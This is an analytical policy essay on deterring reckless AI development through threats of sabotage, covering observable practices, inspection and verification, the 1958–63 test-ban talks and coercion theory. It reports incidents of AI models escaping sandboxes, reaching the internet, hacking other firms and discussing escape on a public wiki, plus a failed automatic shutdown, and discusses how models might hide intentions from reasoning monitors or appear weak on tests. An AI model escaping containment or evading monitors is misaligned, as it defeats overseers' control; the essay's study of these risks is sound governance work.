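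MIRI would prefer to draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can monitor more easily. However, a careful project may need as many chips as a reckless one, so this would be another progress trigger, and being careful would not protect a project from the threat.

### What outsiders can observe

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments would struggle even to follow a rival's AI development. They watch chips, computing power and data centers, but a better algorithm can matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Progress may also be too fast for intelligence services to keep up with,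 and the work is spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. Spying can also inflame the rivalry, because an agent who learns how a rival trains its models can steal the method.

A false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips and order sabotage, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a powerful new model architecture until it was too late to respond.

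Arnold is concerned with progress, and conduct is in some ways harder to observe. Satellite images of a data center don't show whether its engineers are careful. But the threatener no longer has to estimate how close its rival is to superintelligence, and can ask narrower questions about particular practices. Arnold expects states to understate their progress to avoid sabotage. If conduct were the trigger, they would probably have more reason to exaggerate their precautions, which an inspector could at least ask to see.

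### Five practices a threat could punish

Autonomous AI research without human review is the practice that most worries Hendrycks and Khoja, and probably the hardest to identify from outside. Spies might learn that a company was running a huge fleet of AI agents without learning what the agents were doing. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI has put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. A fleet of that size designing new AI systems might look much the same. A target could also fake the review by having employees approve whatever the AI proposed. The temptation to do so would grow as AI sped up, because real review would hold the research back more.

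Training advanced models with live internet access is easier to define. A model in training may not yet have learned to behave safely, and if it can reach the internet, it can harm people outside the company. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model got around the controls isolating it during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold.

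On September 20, another OpenAI model found a gap in the internet address filter and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Later that month, it said it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

Outsiders can see a model's internet access only when the model uses it. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that researchers found 18,000 messages that self-identified OpenAI agents had posted on a German wiki over six weeks, some of them about escaping their restricted environment. The researchers also linked visits to the site to OpenAI's internet addresses, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki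 to Bypass Restrictions*. A connected model that behaved well would leave no such trail, so the absence of one is weak evidence that a model is offline. A dishonest target could also show inspectors an isolated cluster and train its best model elsewhere. Compliance is slow at first, and OpenAI reported great cost and delays while it tightened the security of its research systems. Much of that cost is probably one-time, but developers also need offline substitutes for tasks such as web search.

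The September escape also shows why a threatener might punish the lack of a tested way to halt a run. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if that system goes down.

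Satellites can't detect a halt system, but an inspector could test one by timing how quickly it stops jobs. The easiest way to cheat would be to leave the most dangerous jobs unconnected to it. Once built, the system should slow research very little, apart from false alarms. OpenAI expects its staff to pause any activity that triggered a highest-priority alert if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

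Poor security for model weights could also trigger a threat. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone who copies them can run it. The threatener can test a rival's security by having its own hackers try to steal the weights, but if they succeed, it has little reason to object to the weak security. Better security also keeps out saboteurs. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, so a threatener might demand strong protection for the weights but object to strong protection for the data center. These demands are partly compatible, since protecting a file doesn't require building the data center underground, but good defenses against theft would also hinder cyberattacks. A target could fake compliance by guarding the official copy of the weights and keeping other copies on less secure machines. Real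 protection would slow the target's project, because security takes time and effort that developers could spend on research.

The last candidate is concealing incidents. Outsiders sometimes have their own evidence, because a system that escapes may damage somebody else's computers, but they may learn of the incident late. An OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026, but the authorities were not notified until September. If an escape stays inside the company, there may be no outside witness, and a target could build a reputation for honesty by reporting small incidents while hiding a serious one. Writing a report takes less time than stopping work to investigate, as OpenAI did in September.

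### OpenAI's rules as a possible standard

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) is enough to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞 describes three barriers between a model in training and the internet. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and the network cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

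A threatener could turn these measures into a demand, such as "Train your strongest models offline, monitor everything they do, and be able to stop them within one minute." Each part is much more specific than "be careful", and an inspector could check most of it without learning how the model works. The target would also have difficulty dismissing the demand as impossible, since a leading company says it already operates this way.

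Other developers have made related promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the right safeguards are in place. A foreign government could start by asking companies to keep such promises, though an inspector would have less to check in a promise to stop "if necessary" than in a one-minute limit.

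It's uncertain how much of a project's computing power monitoring would take. OpenAI says it takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company hasn't said how much of its total computing those models use. If they used half of a project's computing power, monitoring would take about a tenth of the total. A rival with fewer chips might find that harder to bear than OpenAI does, and might suspect an American threatener of choosing the standard because it burdens the rival more.

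Meeting the standard wouldn't prove that a project was safe. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company had its strongest models attack its new barriers, the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI aspires to have a full "safety case" for each major training run, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument about its risks. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A threat that required a safety case that rigorous would punish every developer, because nobody yet knows how to write one.

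### Passing the tests without becoming safer

Once a list of tests decides whether a project gets attacked, its managers have a reason to work on the tests and neglect everything else. In the September escape, the alarm came quickly but the system could not shut itself down, so an inspector who had timed only the alarm would have approved it.

Managers can also follow a sensible rule and miss the risks it leaves out. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor all other uses of models with tools. The July escape began in a cybersecurity evaluation. A foreign government that had copied OpenAI's priorities might also have monitored the wrong activities.

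Some ways of passing safety checks would make a project more dangerous. If each alarm brought an attack closer, developers might train a model until the alarms stopped. That could teach it to behave well, or to keep its intentions out of the written reasoning that monitors read. If stricter rules applied only to strong models, developers might also prefer tests that made a model seem weak. Unannounced tests would help, as would judging a project by whether skilled attackers can break its barriers instead of whether the barriers exist. But anyone who probes the barriers thoroughly also learns how to get through them, so a target would be reluctant to let a hostile state do the testing.

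### Punishing honest reports

A conduct trigger could also penalize a company for its honesty. OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and investigates safety failures whether or not they caused harm. It disclosed in its account of the September escape that a model got out and that the shutdown failed. That account is excellent evidence for a threatener that punishes inadequate means of halting a run, while a more secretive company with worse controls would provide none. Publicity already causes companies trouble at home, since the Hugging Face incident led to a US Senate investigation, but sabotage would be much worse.

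Suppose a project expects a 10% chance of attack if it reports an escape, and a 40% chance if outsiders discover that it hid one. Reporting is safer only if the chance of discovery is above 25%, because 0.25 × 40% = 10%. If protection for honest reporters reduced the chance of attack after reporting to 2%, reporting would be safer whenever the chance of discovery was above 5%. Harsher punishment for concealment would also help, but only if outsiders discovered concealed incidents often enough to worry the project.

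American aviation has a version of this protection. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule can report it to a confidential program run by NASA. If they report it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally won't fine them or suspend their license. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or aircraft accidents. A similar rule for AI could spare a project that promptly reported an escape, preserved the evidence and fixed the fault, while still allowing punishment for concealment and deliberate recklessness. Reports could go to a body that both governments trusted, just as pilots report to NASA rather than to the regulator.

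The comparison is imperfect because a pilot's report about a missed instruction doesn't make anybody afraid of the pilot, while a report that a model broke out of a secure system and hacked another company reveals how capable the model is. A threatener could keep its promise not to punish the escape and still become more frightened of the project. The reporting rules could cover only the cause and the repair, not the model's abilities, though these may be hard to separate in a serious escape.

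The rules would also have to define "prompt". If the deadline ran from the incident, a company that discovered an old escape would already have missed the deadline and might as well stay silent. A company could protect itself from a deadline that ran from discovery by not looking hard for escapes. A threatener could mostly avoid both problems by counting from discovery and separately requiring monitoring that makes discovery likely.

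## Threats triggered by refusing verification, with inspection as the way out

Most of the practices that a conduct trigger would punish cannot be seen from outside a project, so a threatener needs access to the project before it can judge them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to secure that access, but MIRI objects that this is circular. A threat about recursion can hardly win access for inspectors if the threatener needs inspectors to see whether a recursion has begun.

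### Punishing the refusal

A government can carry out a threat triggered by refusing inspection without first knowing whether the project is safe, because it knows whether its inspectors got in. Before sending them, it only needs to know that the data center exists, which satellite images can usually show.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) comes close to proposing such a threat. Under its plan, the United States and China would station inspectors in each other's leading AI companies. If either country refused or later withdrew access, the other could still slow it down with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs.

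A threatener can only detect refusal at sites it knows to ask about. A state could open ten data centers to inspectors and keep quiet about an eleventh. A host might also refuse only in part, by admitting inspectors three days late, keeping them out of one building or forbidding them to question staff. The demand therefore has to specify the sites, the notice period and what inspectors may see. Under a rule such as "entry to any listed building within 48 hours", both governments would know when a delay had become a refusal.

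This clarity has a drawback, because the threat now compels instead of deterring. A project told to admit foreign inspectors by a deadline has to give way in public, and if it doesn't, the threatener has to act or lose face. MIRI compares such pressure to blackmail and thinks states would have reason to resist it, although a threatener might have no better option short of war. It adds that anything a state learned this way would need the utmost scrutiny, presumably because a host forced to admit inspectors will try to control what they find.

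A threat triggered by refusing inspection may also penalize a safe project. If a careful project turns inspectors away, the threatener must either attack it or show that the threat was empty. A threat triggered by unsafe conduct would lead to an attack on that project only by mistake.

Whether a refusal deserves punishment depends partly on what the target has agreed to. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation. Governments can also presume that whoever refuses is hiding something worse, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation. If the target never promised access, that presumption is the only ground for punishment, and it may be wrong.

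### What a refusal reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a threatener can infer:

P(unsafe, given refusal) = (u × a) / (u × a + (1 − u) × b)

*u* is the share of projects that are unsafe, *a* is the share of unsafe projects that refuse inspection, and *b* is the share of safe projects that refuse. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose 30 of 100 projects are unsafe, and 90% of those (27) refuse verification. If 10% of the 70 safe projects (7) also refuse, a project that refuses has a 79% chance of being unsafe (27 out of 34). If half of the safe projects (35) refuse, the chance falls to 44% (27 out of 62). If 90% of them refuse, it falls to 30%, which is what the threatener believed before asking.

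Consent is also evidence of safety. A project that consents has less than a 5% chance of being unsafe when 10% of safe projects refuse, and still only an 8% chance when half refuse. In the second case, consent lowers the threatener's estimate of that chance by 22 percentage points, while refusal raises it by 14. The threatener learns this before any inspection, provided that unsafe projects expect inspectors to catch them. If they thought they could fool the inspectors, more of them would consent, and consent would be weaker evidence of safety.

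How sure a threatener needs to be depends on how it weighs two mistakes, sparing an unsafe project and attacking a safe one. If it considers them equally bad, it should attack only when the chance of danger is above 50%, which would justify an attack at 79% but not at 44%. If it considers sparing an unsafe project four times as bad, the threshold drops to 20%. Refusal would then justify an attack in both cases, but so would the original 30%. A government with that threshold would have reason to attack every project that had not consented to inspection, including those it had never asked.

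A harsher penalty can make refusal more informative, up to a point. Safe projects with minor reasons for refusing, such as inconvenience, would accept inspection. Unsafe projects would gain less by accepting, because they would expect the inspectors to expose them. But a harsher penalty won't persuade a safe project that expects the inspection to ruin it. Only changing the inspection can do that.

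Governments have misread refusals before. Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of weapons programs that Iraq had in fact suspended.

### Why a safe project might refuse

A full account of what a project does with its chips would include its model weights and algorithms, which a rival could copy. Baker and colleagues consider this the most sensitive information inspection would involve.

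A list of who owns large numbers of chips, and where, is less useful to a competitor but could help an enemy choose military targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar danger. However, knowing those locations was not enough to let either superpower escape retaliation, whereas a saboteur who knows where all the data centers are may be able to stop the project.

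Satellites can already find the largest data centers, so the list alone might reveal little. An inspector inside could learn much more, such as which building holds the main training cluster and which cooling system serves it. Hendrycks and colleagues name cooling systems and nearby power plants as possible targets of cyberattack. Even an entirely careful company might not want a hostile government to have that information.

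AI Frontiers treats secrecy as a smaller concern, arguing that secrets leak anyway. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal messaging systems, and foreign governments can bribe them or hack their computers. This is a fair point about research ideas but less convincing about model weights, because a thief may get one copy of one model, while an inspector with standing access to a company's files could see every new version. And if rivals could steal everything, they could also check a project's conduct without inspectors.

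### Transparency against security

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman have a general theory of why such bargains fail. Rival states often spend fortunes on weapons when both would be better off agreeing not to. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect it. But the inspection may reveal too much to the rival.

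In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret while another monitors it and may respond with force or an arms race. For a deal to be possible, monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal (the security requirement).

If we leave out the discounting of future gains, their condition for cheating not to pay is

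(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value that the deal creates, which the cheater can lose, *G* is the gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected punishment, and the right side is the temptation.

With invented values of 10 for *S*, 20 for *G* and 0.5 for *k*, monitors need only a 6% chance of detecting a secret effort that has a 10% chance of success per period. If the chance of success rises to 30%, they need a 36% chance of detecting it. Faster AI research would probably have a similar effect, so inspections that suffice today might not suffice once AI systems do most of the research.

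The security requirement sets a maximum level of monitoring, and the transparency requirement sets a minimum. A deal is possible only if the maximum is at least as high as the minimum. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and even if the monitoring were imperfect.

A threat of sabotage makes the target worse off without a deal, so the target has more to lose by cheating and the threatener can accept less transparency. But a threatener that has prepared to sabotage data centers can also do more damage with what its inspectors learn, so the target can safely show them less. The threat therefore helps only if it lowers the minimum transparency the threatener needs by more than it lowers the maximum the target can safely allow.

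Coe and Vaynman compare their theory with three historical settings, including the period between the world wars. Naval powers managed to limit large warships in that period because spies could count them in the shipyards. They did not limit armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. They picked cases whose outcomes were already known, so the evidence shows that the trade-off can make important negotiations fail, but not how often it does.

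The trade-off is worst when a state keeps other secrets where inspectors need to look. Inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear material by visiting a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning that material into weapons, they might have to visit many military bases, which hold other secrets. AI development resembles both cases. Large data centers are conspicuous, so counting them reveals little, but evidence of how a company trains its models is in the same code, logs and weights that it most wants to protect (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026).

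Negotiators have sometimes reduced the problem by limiting what inspections reveal. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, to enforce a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. American officials eventually realized that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round of talks, they proposed intrusive inspections at a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The plan could have missed some Soviet violations, but both governments accepted its risks, and it helped make the 1987 treaty possible. A state that demands access to a rival's AI projects could likewise ask whether it would admit the rival's inspectors on equal terms.

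### A route through inspection

The target needs to know in advance what it must do, what inspectors will learn, and what it will get in return. Every organization with thousands of high-end AI chips would first declare to inspectors where the chips are and what it uses them for. It would report the sensitive parts, such as weights and training code, through technology that lets inspectors test them but not copy them.

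Inspectors would then check that the declaration was complete. AI Frontiers suggests requiring the leading chip producers to share their production and sales records, comparing these with the chips that projects declare, and looking for hidden data centers in satellite images and electricity use. If a country had bought a million chips and declared 950,000, the missing 50,000 would be enough for several secret clusters of the size that Baker and colleagues worry about.

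Hidden work can also take place inside a declared data center. To find it, inspectors could measure how much power the chips use and check whether the declared jobs account for all of it. But if the measurements were off by 5% in a cluster of 100,000 chips, the developer could use 5,000 of them for something else. As clusters grow, the measurements have to become more accurate to catch a secret project of the same size.

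Inspectors could next rerun part of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the declared code and data produce the declared model. They could then test whether the model, data and code follow the rules. Some rules that a conduct trigger might enforce need other methods, since a developer's general security practices don't show up in its code. Network monitors could help show whether a training cluster was offline, and interviews could show whether people really reviewed the designs of new AI systems.

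A cheater will target whichever of these checks is easiest to evade. If three of the four checks each had a 90% chance of catching a violation and the fourth had a 20% chance, the system would catch a sensible cheater about 20% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent methods for each check. Two such methods that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have a 75% chance.

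The inspectors would report only a verdict, such as "complies", "does not comply" or "unclear". Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI system that would examine code and commands inside the data center and might reveal only whether the facility was creating new destabilizing models. That would suit a progress trigger but not a conduct trigger, because a careful project could be creating such models too. For a conduct trigger, the inspectors would have to report whether the project had kept to the agreed methods.

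Even short answers can reveal a lot if inspectors ask enough questions. A thousand pass-or-fail answers would contain far too little information to reconstruct a model, but they could show in detail what it can do. Both sides should therefore agree on the number and subject of the tests, but not on the exact questions, because a target that knew them could prepare its model to pass.

An "unclear" verdict shouldn't count as failure because, as Coe and Vaynman note, false alarms make deals harder to sustain. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, then investigating the particular problem, and only later demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary pause.

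A project that passed inspection would be protected from attack for a fixed period, though whether it could believe that promise is a separate problem. The period has to be limited because inspectors can only judge past conduct, and the project could become reckless the next day. A sensible limit would be less than the time needed to do something seriously unsafe. If a prohibited training run took 90 days, inspectors who returned after 60 could catch it before it finished, but 180 days of protection would cover the whole run. Improvements made after the main training run can take much less time, so inspectors would also need continuous monitoring or the right to visit unannounced.

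Very short periods of protection would require frequent inspections, and each visit disrupts work and exposes more secrets. A fixed end date could also create a new deadline to rush toward. A project that applied for renewal on time should therefore remain protected until it receives a verdict. Otherwise, the threatener could end the protection by sending its inspectors late.

Finally, the target needs a way to appeal. Suppose inspectors wrongly fail a safe project 5% of the time and visit every two months. The project would then have about a 26% chance of at least one wrongful failure each year. If a second, independent and equally accurate team had to confirm each failure, the chance would fall to about 1.5%. But unsafe projects could appeal too. If each team caught 90% of them, the two together would catch 81%, and an unsafe project would gain time while it waited. The threatener could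 reduce this problem by requiring the project to pause the disputed work during an appeal.

A third party that ran verification and reported only whether each state was complying could, in principle, remove the conflict between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman warn that each state would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep out the other side's spies. Daley imagines a technical secretariat governed jointly by the United States and China. It would receive narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and request access when something looked wrong. The two governments would decide in advance what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

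### What is ready now

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could eventually check compliance on its own. The table shows their assessment from July 2025.

| Layer | How it works | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a trustworthy record of what they run | Developers may have to replace insecure chips, and the two sides may not trust the manufacturer |
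| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers still have to develop the analysis and secure devices |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signals, while trusted computers rerun samples of the work | Engineers still have to develop reliable estimates and ways to detect faked work |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
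| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | It is adversarial, and third parties can't easily check the findings |

The methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Those that rely on hardware could eventually leave less room for error and protect secrets better, but Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but many of these systems have not yet been built or attacked.

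The most advanced of the confidential methods is probably Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties combine encrypted information for use by one program that both have approved. The chip then signs the result to show that it came from that program. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Those partners were willing, but a government trying to save its main AI project from sabotage would have a strong motive to try to break it. Baker and colleagues have reasons to think that attackers could break current versions.

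Little in the 2026 sources suggests that the hardware is now ready for such an opponent. AI Frontiers is optimistic about inspection in general but accepts that near-term tools for protecting secrets are not yet robust. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the appeal.

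AI Frontiers proposes a method that needs no new technology, which it calls whole-lab inspection. Inspectors would work alongside a company's staff and have read-only access to its messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. AI systems would search this material for possible violations, which people would then investigate. The inspectors could check how long AI agents worked without supervision, whether the agents had started training runs on their own, and whether an emergency shutdown worked. A trigger based on conduct needs to cover these kinds of behavior, which counting chips would miss.

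*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had already argued that physical inspection can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. This is probably true if inspectors only need to be able to find violations. But inspection works by giving them more access, which makes the security requirement harder to meet. The methods that are ready now are mostly the ones a threatened project has the best reasons to refuse. In the earlier example, if a threatener demanded whole-lab inspection tomorrow, half of the safe projects might refuse.

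Using AI to read the logs would help with their volume, but both sides would need to trust the AI. A target that supplied it might train it to overlook violations, while a threatener might supply one that passed on more than the agreed verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues call confidential AI verifiers "speculative but increasingly plausible" and think they could do better than people, who might remember or leak what they saw. Daley warns that better AI analysis can detect more violations but can also deduce more secrets from the same records. A target might therefore want to hand over fewer records as the inspectors' tools improved.

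Inspection can work without catching every violation. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes making cheating detectable and its consequences severe enough that complying becomes the sensible choice. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which imperfect monitoring can support a deal. But governments must still agree on how much uncertainty to accept, and the United States and the Soviet Union once failed to agree when they were only four inspections a year apart.

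### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 to 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect most explosions from far away but could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors.

In a letter preserved in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), the negotiator Arthur Dean explained that the United States had originally wanted to inspect one in every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had estimated no more than 60 such events a year, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, so the United States would have wanted up to 20. As detection improved, Dean lowered the figure to between eight and ten. By April 1963, the United States was asking for seven inspections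 and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

Suppose there were 60 unexplained tremors a year, inspectors chose among them at random, and a visit always revealed the truth. If one tremor was a secret test, three inspections would have a 5% chance of finding it and seven would have a 12% chance. If five were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 23% with three inspections and 47% with seven. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors, but they might also fail to find proof. Seven inspections were therefore meaningfully better than three, especially for detecting a series of tests, but neither number came close to guaranteeing detection.

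Dean thought that a quota of two or three inspections a year would in practice mean one. He argued that the United States could never risk using its last inspection of the year, and that after the first there would be a great debate about whether to use another. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) contains a letter in which President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, raised the idea of spreading the quota over several years, which would have allowed more flexibility. For AI, protection that expires on a fixed date would reduce the difficulty in another way, because the next routine inspection would fall due without either government having to accuse the other.

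The Soviet government treated its offer of two or three inspections as a political concession. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*, the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin said the offer was not an opening bid. He said his government opposed even a single inspection in principle and had made the offer to help the Americans with their domestic difficulties. His American counterpart, William Foster, replied that a quota was worthless if the inspections could not take place. They agreed on neither the number nor the procedures because the Soviet side wanted to settle the number first and the Americans the procedures.

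They had also misunderstood each other. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) shows that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed Dean had offered to accept between two and four inspections, which Dean denied. Dean also could not tell from the Soviet proposal whether inspectors would have a right to come or would need an invitation each time. If the United States had been threatening to punish refusal, the two governments could have gone to war over whether the Soviet proposal counted as a refusal.

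Soviet fear of spying was the other obstacle. In 1961, the Soviet Union said that the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies" (Time, *World Test Ban Chronology*). Kennedy told Khrushchev that he would not let inspection be combined with gathering other information, and he offered precautions for the inspectors' journeys and for sensitive defense sites. But *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that American officials under Eisenhower had also valued inspection as a way to open up Soviet society, so the suspicion had some basis.

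Khrushchev later gave a different reason for keeping inspectors out. In his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, he wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Memoirs can be unreliable, but this admission is unflattering, which makes it easier to believe. If it is true, Americans would have been wrong to infer from his resistance that he planned to cheat, because he had reason to refuse either way. A state that is behind in AI might likewise turn inspectors away to hide how far behind it is, and its rival might take the refusal as a sign of a dangerous secret project.

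The gap between the two sides might have been narrower than it looked. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if they could agree on how to carry them out. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff were deeply skeptical, and their opposition could have led the Senate to reject a treaty. In July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the final talks in Moscow.

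The three governments then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they did not need inspectors, but not underground. Fallout decreased, but underground testing became routine and both superpowers kept developing new weapons. Governments that couldn't agree on AI inspections might similarly limit only the chips and data centers that they can count from outside. Any threat used to enforce such limits would again be triggered by progress.

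## Assurances that a compliant project will be spared

A project that passes inspection is safe only if the threatener keeps its promise to leave it alone. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that the victim of a threat must be able to see that his own behavior decides whether he suffers. Someone who says "One more step and I shoot" must also convey that the victim will be safe if he stops, because otherwise the threat may terrify him but gives him no choice.

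Ransomware attacks can fail when victims have no assurance that paying will restore their files. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly describes the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which hackers linked to North Korea encrypted files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for their return. Victims had no reason to doubt the threat, since the hackers had already carried it out. But they also had little reason to think that paying would bring the files back, and after a week only about 300 had paid. Some of the others probably had backups, so the lack of assurance can't explain every refusal.

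Promises are more credible in deterrence than in compellence. A state that deters usually hasn't acted yet and only has to keep holding back. A state that compels has often started the punishment already and must promise to stop. It must also persuade the target that giving in once won't invite another demand. In Schelling's example, someone who orders an opponent back a mile at gunpoint has to promise not to try for a second mile. Schelling thought that little except a long record of keeping such promises would make this one believable. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) later tested that idea. A demand to admit inspectors is compellent, so the promise that goes with it is harder to make credible.

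How believable an assurance is also depends on the penalty. Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, points out that a state can usually keep a promise not to use force by doing nothing, but has to act to lift sanctions. A promise to end covert sabotage of AI projects may be the hardest to make believable, because the target cannot see whether the sabotage has stopped. If a training run failed a month after the target complied, the target would suspect the threatener even if the cause was an ordinary bug.

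### How often threats work

According to Pauly, American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the count. Militarily stronger states in general have got what they demanded in about 36% of their compellent threats, and the average across major studies is 35%. Threats against nuclear programs look far more successful, since Pauly finds that the target made some concession in 15 of 21 attempts (71%).

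That figure depends on a generous definition of success, which counts closing a facility or canceling a purchase even if the concession was temporary. In Pauly's list, four of the 15 concessions have an end date and a fifth, South Africa's in 1977, has only a single year. Counting those five as failures would lower the success rate to 48%. Pauly also tries adding two countries that the mere prospect of sanctions probably deterred, which raises the rate to 74%. If he instead adds, as failures, the programs that rivals considered confronting but didn't, and one that a rival attacked without making demands, the rate falls but stays above 50%.

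For AI, the generous definition would count a company that paused a training run for a month and then resumed it. Four of the 15 nuclear concessions came from West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, which were unusually dependent on American protection. China isn't, so the lower general rates are probably a better guide to how it would respond.

### The assurance dilemma

The usual theory of coercion uses a decision tree. The coercer makes a threat or stays silent. If it makes a threat, the target concedes or defies. If the target defies, the coercer punishes it or backs down. The tree ends if the target concedes, because punishing leaves the coercer worse off and it should have no reason to punish once it has what it wants.

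Pauly adds another branch, on which the coercer decides whether to punish a target that has conceded. The target thinks about this branch before it chooses. Its choice comes down to a comparison, which we can write as

(d − c) × P > K

Here *d* is the chance of punishment after defiance, *c* is the chance of punishment after compliance, *P* is the harm the punishment would do, and *K* is what the target loses by complying. The target complies if the left side is larger. The formula and the numbers that follow are illustrations and don't come from Pauly.

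Suppose the target would lose 100 if punished and 30 if it gave in. If it expects an 80% chance of punishment for defying and a 40% chance after complying, then complying reduces its expected loss from punishment by 40, which is more than the 30 it gives up. Now suppose the target discovers that the threatener has hidden malicious code in its data centers' power systems. This makes the threat more believable, so the expected chance of punishment for defying rises to 95%. But the code will still be there after the target complies, so the expected chance of punishment after complying also rises, to 70%. Complying now reduces the expected loss from punishment by only 25, which is less than 30, so the target defies the threat.

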